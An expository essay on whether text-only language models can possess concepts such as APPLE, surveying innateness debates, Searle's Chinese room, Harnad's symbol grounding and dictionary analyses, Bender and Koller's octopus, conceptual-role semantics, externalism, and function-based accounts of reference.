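Empiricists usually reply that an innate way of learning is not an innate concept. An infant who automatically looks at moving things does not thereby have the concept ANIMAL, and Prinz already allows for innate perceptual representations. Researchers also disagree about whether what infants have should count as concepts. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) answers the 25 commentaries on her book, which include questions about where early knowledge ends and perception or thought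 begins.

Laurence and Margolis accept the distinction but argue that rationalism never depended on innate concepts alone. For them, the main question is whether the unlearned basis of learning includes mechanisms specialised for particular subjects, such as animals or numbers, or only general-purpose ones. Carey's example of a specialised mechanism comes from the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates at night. Young buntings learn to find their way by watching the night sky, and those raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars can end up permanently disoriented. They learn the star map from experience, but with a mechanism that is of little use for anything else. As Rule and Piantadosi note, it is doubtful that the bunting acquires a concept.

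Drawing the line this way makes the dispute easier to test, but it also brings the two sides closer together. Laurence and Margolis discuss Mandler's theory among the empiricist alternatives to their own, although it includes about sixteen innate primitives. Similarly, Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping*, points out that something can depend on experience without being learned. Children need to eat to grow taller, for example, but they do not learn to grow.

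The argument over these questions has continued since the book appeared. Machery (2026), in *Concepts at the Interface*, names it as an example of philosophers reopening old questions about concepts after a fifteen-year lull. Rule and Piantadosi agree with Laurence and Margolis that people can learn new concepts. But Laurence and Margolis think a new primitive concept extends the range of thoughts a mind could ever have, while Rule and Piantadosi think it probably only makes more of that range usable. An atomist could reply that a mind able to run any program is still not thinking about apples until something connects it to them.

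### Starting structure and causal links in machines

Fodor's argument applies to neural networks as much as to children. Rule and Piantadosi explain that a network's design fixes the possible settings of its weights, and training only chooses among them. By Fodor's reasoning, a network that learns to recognise apples could represent them before training. But the same untrained network could equally have learned to recognise tractors or translate Finnish, so we learn almost nothing about the network by calling all these abilities innate.

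The version of rationalism that Laurence and Margolis defend suggests that what a learner starts with may matter more than how many senses it has. A robot that began with a tendency to divide the world into objects, and to assume that natural things have hidden natures, might learn APPLE from a few poor photographs. A robot without these tendencies might have a camera, a gripper and a chemical sensor and still learn only which readings tend to go together. Text-only models start with random numbers and a very general learning procedure. If such a model comes to treat a painted apple as an apple, that judgement does not require specialised starting structure. Children might still need such structure, because the model was trained on far more words than any child hears, and the people who wrote them already believed in hidden natures.

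Atomism makes sensory richness even less important. A machine with one chemical sensor could meet Fodor's conditions if apples reliably triggered one of its internal symbols, and if anything else that triggered the symbol did so only because apples did. The machine would also need to combine the symbol with others, which a simple fruit sorter cannot do. A machine with excellent cameras would fail if round red things in general triggered its symbol, and apples did so only because they are round and red. We could test which kind of machine we had by showing it a wax apple, letting it discover the wax, and seeing whether it stopped treating the thing as an apple.

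## The argument that words alone cannot give a machine the concept

Fodor and Barsalou both require some connection between the concept APPLE and the fruit. A text-only model is connected to apples only through what people have written, and many philosophers and scientists think this is too little to give it the concept, however much it reads. Three thought experiments, from 1980, 1990 and 2020, support this view. They rest on different premises, some of which language models have since undermined.

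### Answers from a locked room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers conclude, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they contained general information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

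The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules written in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes back are answers. With good enough rules, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He could correctly answer that the apple in a story was rotten without knowing that the story was about fruit.

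Searle also answers questions in English, and to outsiders his answers in the two languages look equally good. But he understands no Chinese, although he has everything a programmer could give a computer. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

A common objection is that the man is only part of a system of man, rules and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that a story was about hamburgers. His critics can say that the memorised rules form a second system in his head, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle responds that the only reason to believe this is that the answers are good, and that whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute.

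Searle assumes that if the man in the room does not understand Chinese, no program he carries out does either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1984 thought experiment that casts doubt on this. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they understood English, and they would be wrong. So the Chinese room gives us a good reason not to treat fluent answers as proof of understanding, but a weaker reason to think that no program could understand anything.

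### A dictionary with no way in

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds others, looks those up and finds more. This would be hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language. People have deciphered ancient languages from little more, because they could draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks no one could learn a first language this way, because every definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols. The symbol grounding problem is his name for the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

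Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a learner has three kinds of representation. For apples, it would work like this:

1. Iconic representations are traces that preserve the shape of what reached the senses. By comparing them, the learner can tell two apples apart and judge how alike they are.
2. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish apples from things the learner might confuse with them, such as tomatoes. They let the learner identify an apple and name it. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
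3. Symbolic representations are strings of names that describe further categories.

The third kind is needed because names also have to combine into statements. Even a fruit sorter could reliably produce the name "apple" in front of apples. Harnad's example is a person who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. If she learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could in principle identify one at first sight. Her concept ZEBRA is connected to the world through her concepts HORSE and STRIPES.

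In 1990 Harnad criticised programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and he did not count neural networks among them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that Searle's criticism, unlike Harnad's, covered both kinds of system. Today's language models are neural networks that calculate with vectors, so they might seem to escape Harnad's criticism. In his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad answers that mathematical symbols are symbols too, and that a machine can calculate with them without understanding what they stand for.

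A better defence of Harnad would be that the network he proposed learns from sensory traces of apples, whereas a text-only model receives tokens. Its token for "apple" resembles an apple no more than a Chinese character does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still applies the symbol grounding problem in this way, treating text as ungrounded for the same reason as logical symbols.

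### How many words need direct grounding

If some words need a direct connection to the world and definitions can give the meanings of the rest, how many words need that connection? *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turned this question into a mathematical problem. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out answers for four English dictionaries.

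They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define. A learner can learn a word from its definition once she knows all the words in the definition, but loops can prevent this. If a dictionary defines an apple as a round red fruit and red as the colour of a ripe apple, someone who knows neither "apple" nor "red" must learn one of them from the world before she can look up the other. To learn the whole dictionary, she must therefore learn at least one word in every loop from the world, and any set of words that includes one from every loop is enough to define all the others.

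To find the smallest such set, the researchers first removed every word that no definition used. This left other words unused, so they removed those too, and continued until they could remove no more. About a tenth of each dictionary remained, which they call the kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set | Share of words analysed |
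|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The results for the two larger dictionaries are close approximations, because the exact minimum is very hard to compute. Each dictionary has a huge number of sets of the smallest size, since a learner can often break a loop at any of several words.

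APPLE need not be in the set. Suppose a child has learned ROUND, RED, FRUIT and EAT from balls, tomatoes, pears and dinners, but has never come across an apple. Someone tells her that an apple is a round red fruit that people eat. She can already recognise or do what all four words describe, so she has a good chance of picking out the apple in a bowl of pears and bananas. With a few more words, she can then learn "cider" and "orchard" by definition.

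Her definition is rough, since it also fits cherries and leaves out Granny Smiths. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, replies that a description only has to separate a thing from what the learner might confuse it with, and that a speaker can always add to it. Someone could tell the child that apples are bigger than plums, have small brown seeds in a core, and are sometimes green. This avoids Fodor's objection that hardly any words have exact definitions, because the child needs only enough information to identify apples.

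On Harnad's argument, a learner needs only enough experience to ground a starting vocabulary, not a separate experience for every concept. Using the largest of these dictionaries, a learner who had directly grounded about 1,400 words could in principle learn the other 90,000 from definitions. Harnad can therefore agree with Locke about the child in the far north who hears about apples from a sailor. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also share Locke's exception for new sensations, such as an unfamiliar flavour. In his blog post, Harnad adds that people need not all ground the same words directly. A person born blind could learn what an apple is from a description that uses firmness instead of colour.

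The figures show how far definitions can reach, but they are not necessarily a recipe for learning a language. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored grammar and word order, and used only the first meaning of each word. Between 51% and 84% of the words in the smallest sets came from a densely connected core of the kernel. Core words are on average no more concrete than words outside the kernel, so many of them may be hard to teach by pointing. The researchers think people almost certainly don't ground one minimal set first and then learn everything else by definition. They expect people to mix experience and description throughout their lives.

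A text-only model has no directly grounded words. In Harnad's view it therefore has no indirectly grounded ones either, because a definition can ground a word only if the words in it are already grounded for the learner. More text adds definitions, but it does not connect any word directly to what it refers to.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller developed the argument specifically for language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

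M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use expression *e* to convey intention *i*. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A model trained only to predict text receives many expressions but no intentions, and Bender and Koller argue that this is too little information to learn M.

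They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

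As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus may pass for B. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus cannot build one, because it does not know what "coconut" and "rope" stand for. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires reasoning and connecting words to real things.

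Bender and Koller use two simpler cases to show what information is missing. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. It then has to say what a program will output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but think the unfairness proves their point, because the training data leave out what the model would need. They accept that a model might learn some meaning if its text came with photographs or with records of whether people had understood each other.

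### From words to tables of measurements

The same question arises for a learner that receives numbers instead of sentences. Suppose it trains on a grower's spreadsheet with one row for each apple. The columns give the sugar content of the juice, the diameter in millimetres and the percentage of red light the skin reflects. One row reads 13.2, 74, 41. To get those numbers, somebody picked the apple, squeezed it, measured it and put it under a lamp. People gave the units their meaning by tying them to physical standards, which the table doesn't contain.

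Tables of measurements differ from text in two ways, so the argument about text may not apply to them unchanged, even though Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues regard numbers as a special case of words. First, the form of the word "apple" is arbitrary. If everyone had always used "gearbox" for the fruit and "apple" for the machine part, the patterns in text would be just as informative. The unit of a measurement is arbitrary too, but the order and spacing of the numbers are not. An apple with a diameter of 80 millimetres is larger than one of 70, by as much as that one is larger than one of 60. The table therefore preserves some of the ways in which apples vary, which makes it more like Harnad's iconic representations than like a dictionary. Second, its entries do not define one another, so it does not have a dictionary's circularity. A learner might discover that the rows fall into two groups,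 corresponding to two varieties, without having been told that varieties exist.

But the learner still could not tell that the rows were about apples. The same pattern might appear in a table about tomatoes, or about something other than fruit. If the grower converted the diameters to inches, every number in that column would change but the pattern would stay the same, so the learner cannot tell from the pattern how big an apple is. Harnad made a similar point about pictures in 1990, arguing that a camera's image of a horse is causally connected to the horse but does not by itself mean the horse.

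The argument therefore applies only in part. Unlike a dictionary, the table gives the learner information that depends on real apples, but the learner still cannot pick one out. It is ungrounded by Harnad's standard, which is the ability to recognise and handle apples. Bender and Koller's standard could be more lenient. If the table is labelled "apples" and the learner also reads text about apples, the label links words to measurements much as a caption links words to a photograph. The learner would then have some of the extra information that they say text lacks. The numerical format is not the problem under either standard, because a machine that controlled the measuring instruments itself could use the same three numbers to help it find an apple.

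### Meaning, consciousness and behaviour

People often run the three thought experiments together, although they support different claims.

| Argument | About meaning | About consciousness | About behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's room | Following rules about shapes does not give a person or machine knowledge of what the symbols stand for | Searle later extended the conclusion to consciousness | No failure, because he assumes perfect answers |
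| Harnad's dictionary | Words defined only by ungrounded words are ungrounded | Grounding does not guarantee conscious understanding | An ungrounded system cannot recognise or handle apples |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | Form alone carries too little information to learn meaning | No claim | A system trained on form will fail when a new situation calls for knowledge of the world |

The claims about consciousness need separate support. By 2010 Searle was saying that his argument showed that running a program is not enough for consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support that conclusion. Someone could think that a program might understand Chinese without being conscious.

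Searle assumes the answers are already perfect, so better language models cannot refute him. Bender and Koller made claims that better models could refute. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI, and it suggested strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. When they gave it the words "Three plus five equals", its five continuations included seven, six, ten and five, but not eight. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

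This prediction failed almost at once. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text but could add two-digit numbers almost without error when given a few examples. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller also argued that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep saying new things. But language models can write computer programs on request and answer new exam questions, so memorising replies is not the only alternative to learning meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

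A defender could reply that real text is not pure form. Code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with the outputs a program should produce. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide some grounding, though they thought a learner could use them only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Many recent models also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers. This reply is reasonable, but if ordinary text contains enough grounding for arithmetic and programming, an argument about pure form has little bearing on models trained on ordinary text.

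One of their predictions, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, still holds for text-only models. Such a model cannot pick out an apple because it receives no sensory input. But a person who had lost every sense could not pick one out either, and might still think about apples.

### Harnad since ChatGPT

*Language Writ Large*, published in a journal in February 2025, is a dialogue between Harnad and GPT-4, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Harnad admits he has been surprised by what such models can do, but he still denies that they understand anything. He thinks nobody yet understands how they do so well without grounding. He compares them to a dictionary, whose words depend on the grounding of the people who wrote it. Like a textbook, a model can define a new word for a reader who has grounded the words in the definition, but the definition means nothing to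 the model.

He suggests that the models succeed because very large bodies of text contain regularities that keep their output sensible. People who know the world wrote the text, so what they do and do not say may reflect how things are. Training may also make a model's internal representations of members of the same category more alike, and those of different categories less alike, as learning does in people. He offers these ideas as hunches, and he does not think such regularities could ever connect a model's words to anything but other words.

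Harnad also distinguishes the abilities of a system that understands from the feeling of understanding. He grants that GPT-4 has the abilities to an astounding extent, at least in words, but says it lacks the feeling. The dictionary argument does not show that GPT-4 feels nothing, and Harnad admits that nobody knows why feeling should be needed in addition to grounding.

His main standard is still the ability to recognise and handle things. He mentions Helen Keller, who could not see or hear but connected enough words to the world through her other senses to learn the rest through language. In his blog post he writes that a language model inside an independent robot "would have a shot at it" if it could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words stand for, on something like a human scale.

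## The argument that words and a shared language can be enough

Harnad, Bender and Koller all assume that a concept must link a learner to the world by some route other than words. Two arguments challenge this assumption. According to the argument from conceptual role, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, and text records those relations. According to the social argument, "apple" does need a link to the fruit, but speakers of the language have already made that link and a newcomer can borrow it. People often treat the two as one argument, but they differ in what they require, since a thinker with no community could have a concept with the right role, and someone who knows almost nothing about apples could borrow the word.

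### APPLE by its connections

Conceptual-role semantics is the theory that a mental state gets its meaning from its relations to other mental states, especially the inferences that lead to and from it. On this theory, a state means APPLE if someone in that state tends to infer that the thing is a fruit, that it grew on a tree, and that people can bite it or bake it in a pie. FRUIT, TREE, BITE and PIE get their meanings in the same way, partly from their relations to APPLE. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to machines in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

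Piantadosi and Hill begin by denying that meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though there is no such thing. They also know what a postage stamp is, yet a stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent instead of paper. Nobody considers these cases when learning the word, so past examples can't have determined the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think the concept is determined by its role, which is roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

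Relations can even determine which things belong together. In an example from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, the category "prime numbers or apples" seems absurd until we hear about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. The category then makes sense because both are topics of conversation with her.

Text contains evidence about these roles because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They also cite Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that the geometry of a system with several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't determine meaning in a model from its training data or design, and must examine how its internal states relate to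 one another.

They do not think models have everything people have. They treat reference, like colour, as one optional part of a concept's role. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept COCONUT, much as people lacked part of the concept WATER before they knew its chemical composition.

The examples show that some meaningful expressions refer to nothing, but "apple" might still need a referent. Stamps are also an easy case, because people define them by what they are for, whereas a wax apple could play many of an apple's roles in a still life or a shop window without being an apple.

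### The same pattern fitted to different things

The main objection is that one pattern of relations can fit different things. Suppose twelve colours lie at equal distances around a circle, and a model has learned how similar they are to one another. If we move every colour word one step around the circle, "red" takes the place of "orange", but the pattern of similarities stays the same. Including mirror images, 24 arrangements fit equally well, so a learner who knew only the similarities could not tell which colour was red.

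One reply is that real similarities don't form a symmetrical pattern. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a rotated colour circle would no longer match the original. As an invented example, suppose an apple and a pear differ by 2, and each differs from a tractor by 9. We could swap "apple" and "pear" without changing these figures. Now add cider, which differs from the apple by 3, from the pear by 4 and from the tractor by 9. There are 24 ways to pair the four words with the four things, but only one preserves all the differences.

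To check whether real concepts work like this, researchers would need two independent sets of measurements on a common scale. One would give the distances between words inside a model, and the other would give the differences between the things themselves, taken from photographs, instruments or people's judgements. For each possible pairing π of words with things, they could then calculate

mismatch(π) = Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> [d<sub>text</sub>(*i*, *j*) − d<sub>world</sub>(π(*i*), π(*j*))]²

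The sum runs over all pairs of words. Researchers would have to find the pairing with the smallest mismatch without being told any of the correct pairs, and a hundred words allow about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> pairings. They would then have to check whether the pairing they found was right and how much larger the next-smallest mismatch was. If the model put "cider" 3.4 from "apple" and 3.6 from "pear", the correct pairing would have a mismatch of 0.32, and the one that swaps apples and pears would have 0.72. If measurement error reversed those two distances, the wrong pairing would have the smaller mismatch. A good overall match could therefore still swap words that lie close together.

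A stronger form of the objection works no matter how lopsided the pattern is. The mathematician Max Newman published a version of it in 1928, and Hilary Putnam developed another in 1981. Suppose we reinterpret "apple" to refer to tractors and "tractor" to apples. We also reinterpret "grows on" so that it holds between two things whenever the old relation held between the things they replaced. "Apples grow on trees" is still true, and so is every other true sentence if we adjust all the other words in the same way.

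Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that we cannot choose just any relation, because the measure of distance inside a model is fixed and the relations it captures have to be recognisable ones, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. This excludes the reinterpreted "grows on", which nobody would recognise as a relation in nature. The reply is a good answer to the charge that matches are trivial, but it does not explain why a match should make the model's states *about* apples, since a crack in a wall may match the coast of Norway without being a map of it.

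Søgaard adds that models use these distances to draw inferences, and that models whose structure matches better also perform better. So the match, unlike the one in the crack example, is not an accident. He distinguishes weak reference, to some representation of the world such as a set of images, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims to have good evidence only for weak reference.

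Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply the objection even to the word "and". The word may follow the rule that "A and B" holds just when both A and B hold, but an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. They also imagine a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English if the text had the same statistics. That condition is demanding, because people who used "apple" for tractors would seldom write about biting one. The statistics would stay the same only if other words changed meaning to compensate.

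### Borrowing a word from the people who know

The social argument avoids this problem because it does not rely on the pattern to determine what a word refers to. It began in the 1970s with Putnam and Tyler Burge, who argued that what people mean depends partly on things outside their heads, a view called externalism.

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. If he pointed at an elm and said "That's a beech," he would still be saying something false, so his word "beech" refers to beeches. His own knowledge can't explain this, since it is the same for both trees. Putnam argued that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches.

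He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been talking about.

Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He described a patient who believes that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh, and accepts correction when a doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. His earlier thought was a false thought about arthritis. If he had grown up where people also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed a different, true thought.

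Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They compare ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student who texts the same sentence. Luke has read one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though everything he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

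A model that writes "Apples are fruits" has never touched or tasted an apple, but it got the word from people whose use of it goes back to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think Bender and Koller's premise misdescribes the input. The forms a model receives have histories, and those histories may determine what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to them. The question is then whether the model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen find no decisive answer, but note that models talk much more like Luke than ants do.

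Their conclusion is about words, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. This distinction matters for concepts because a greengrocer's sign can refer to apples without having any concepts.

### Why water is not oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not generally determine its reference, even for people. He holds that explaining a fact means explaining why it is so *rather than* otherwise. History can explain why "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth, but not why it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was there every time people met water. Likewise, history can't explain why "apple" refers to the whole apple rather than its skin, since the skin was there whenever people pointed to an apple.

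He considers the reply that chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H<sub>2</sub>O and that ordinary speakers defer to them. But chemists also call drinking water "water", and even in the laboratory what counts as water depends on the experiment. Speakers would have to pick out the right uses in order to defer to them, and that seems to require the beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

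The objection succeeds against the claim that history alone determines reference, but it is weaker against the idea that reference can be borrowed. Something made "apple" refer to whole apples among English speakers, perhaps their interest in eating them, and a later user might inherit that reference without having to fix it again. Luke, for example, need not settle whether "Peano" names a man or the man's left arm. Ostertag himself accepts that model outputs could refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not require deference, though he doubts both.

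### Whether a speaker has to mean it

Intentions matter because Saul Kripke, whose work on names inspired much of this debate, thought that a hearer borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name for the same thing as the speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they have not borrowed its reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye build on this to argue more broadly that words have no meaning on a given occasion unless the speaker has suitable intentions, which they claim language models cannot have. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They argue that she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to every word, since any string of letters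 could have meant something else, and a speaker must somehow settle on one set of conventions.

The intentions they require need not be conscious or expressible. A child has them if she has a concept that corresponds to the word and that concept causes her to say it. They give several reasons why a model does not:

- It receives tokens, which often do not match units of meaning.
- It encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
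- Its training concerns which tokens follow which, so any beliefs it has are about tokens.

The claim about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the first layer, because later layers adjust it to the surrounding text. This removes one reason for thinking that a model cannot separate the two meanings, though it does not show that one of the resulting vectors is about animals. The argument from training is stronger. Piantadosi and Hill reply that training produces structured internal states that cause a model's words, and they think these states probably carry out some implicit planning. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open, but warn against requiring more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

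Other philosophers try to explain the meaning of a model's words without appealing to intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose in *Making AI Intelligible* that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, so a model's use of the name might always refer to a famous boxer, even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, whose copies have meaning even though the machines intend nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopiers, because they preserve an original text, but object that a model often writes sentences that have no original.

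If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply all the meaning by treating a model's output as if a competent speaker had written it. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy point out that this makes it harder to hold models to the truth. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under some reader's interpretation. Baggio and Murphy accept the social argument only in part. They think a word's history may settle what it refers to if it names an individual or a kind of thing, which would include "apple", but not if it is a word like "democracy", or "here" when the speaker has no location. They also deny that models can form intentions to refer.

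### Systems with a job to do

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks what would give a machine concepts and not only words with a history. His answer depends on what the machine is for. On the theory he adopts, an internal state represents something if its function is to carry information about that thing. It has that function because the information helps the whole system do its job.

Butlin imagines a chatbot that advises patients. To recommend the right treatment, it has to track whether a patient has a red rash on the calf, so some of its states would represent skin and rashes, although it receives only text. GPT-3's job was to continue text, which required information about words, so Butlin concludes that it represented only words. It answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but he thought it could do so by tracking which sentences are common. People could use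 it for trivia, but he thinks that only the function that shaped a system determines what its states represent, and GPT-3 was trained only to predict text.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot built to diagnose diseases of apple trees could represent apples. To have the concept APPLE, it would also have to recombine its representations freely. Butlin thinks an effective chatbot would need to do this to form and test a diagnosis.

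Butlin then uses the social argument to explain how the chatbot could have *our* concept. Butlin describes three ways people share concepts through words, and thinks each would work for chatbots. The chatbot could accept correction, for example when it calls a pen mark a "tattoo" and a user explains the difference. It could treat its internal symbol and the public word as certain to refer to the same thing. Or it could track things through other people's reports, as someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who can. A chatbot that has never had a headache would have an unusual conception of headaches, but Butlin thinks it could still share the concept.

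Søgaard finds the division between chatbots and bare language models absurd. Suppose developers train a language model as a chatbot, but it already performs so well that the training changes none of its weights. On Butlin's view the chatbot understands and the original does not, although they are identical. An externalist can reply that duplicates often differ in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, and speakers on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different liquids despite having the same beliefs. This reply reasonably defends a difference in reference, but it is harder to believe that one of two identical programs understands a question and the other does not.

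### Feedback as a link with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to function, but look for it in training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes several senses of "grounding" and argues that only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves Harnad's problem. Linking the word "apple" to a stored image of an apple is not enough, because the image also needs a connection to apples.

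They propose two conditions for referential grounding. For a state to refer to apples, it must carry information about them through some causal route, and a history of learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state can fail to perform its function. Text meets the first condition indirectly, since apples affect people and people write about them, which is also the only way most of us are connected to enriched uranium.

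Training on human feedback can meet the second condition. Developers collect several answers to the same question, and people rank them by standards that include truthfulness. Another model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that this other model scores highly. If the language model writes that apples grow underground, people should rank that answer lower because apples grow on trees. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained this way acquires the function of getting facts right, without a camera or a body. They suggest more tentatively that a prompt demanding accuracy, or training on records of games, might sometimes have a similar effect.

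They argue that giving a language model a body may add nothing. In SayCan, a 2022 project, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. But nobody trained the model on whether the robot brought the apple, so the robot's successes and failures could not give the model's word "apple" a function.

The weak point is that training rewards whatever the people ranking the answers approve of, and they may approve of a confident mistake. So it is unclear whether the model acquires the function of stating facts about apples or of pleasing its judges. The answers that please the judges are more often false when the judges know less. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

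### A thinker with no senses

All these accounts give the machine some indirect contact with the world. Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created in mid-air who could not see, hear or feel even his own limbs, but who would still know that he existed. A pure thinker might also do arithmetic.

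If this is possible, a model's lack of senses is not enough to show that it doesn't think. But thinking about numbers is very different from thinking about apples. Nothing would connect a pure thinker to apples in particular, and without people to talk to, it could not get the concept from anyone else.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe someone closer to a text-only model. Izzy has lived since birth in a chamber that blocks his senses, and his only connection to the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to hold ordinary conversations and to ask people to let him out. Most of us would say he can refer to Peano, and presumably to apples. The case is strong evidence that words can enable a person to refer to something he has never encountered. It is weaker evidence about machines, because Izzy is human and we readily assume he means what he writes.

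The table shows what a text-only model can acquire according to each position. "Inference" means the relations between concepts, and "reference" means a connection with the things themselves. Søgaard suspects that Bender and Koller would agree, if pressed, that such a model can acquire inference.

| Position | What a text-only model has |
|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Neither, if it has learned from form alone |
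| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Neither; readers supply the meaning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Inference, which is already much of meaning |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Both, if it belongs to a speech community |
| Ostertag | Reference unproven, since history alone does not secure it |
| Butlin | No reference to things if it only predicts text; both if it is a chatbot with a suitable job |
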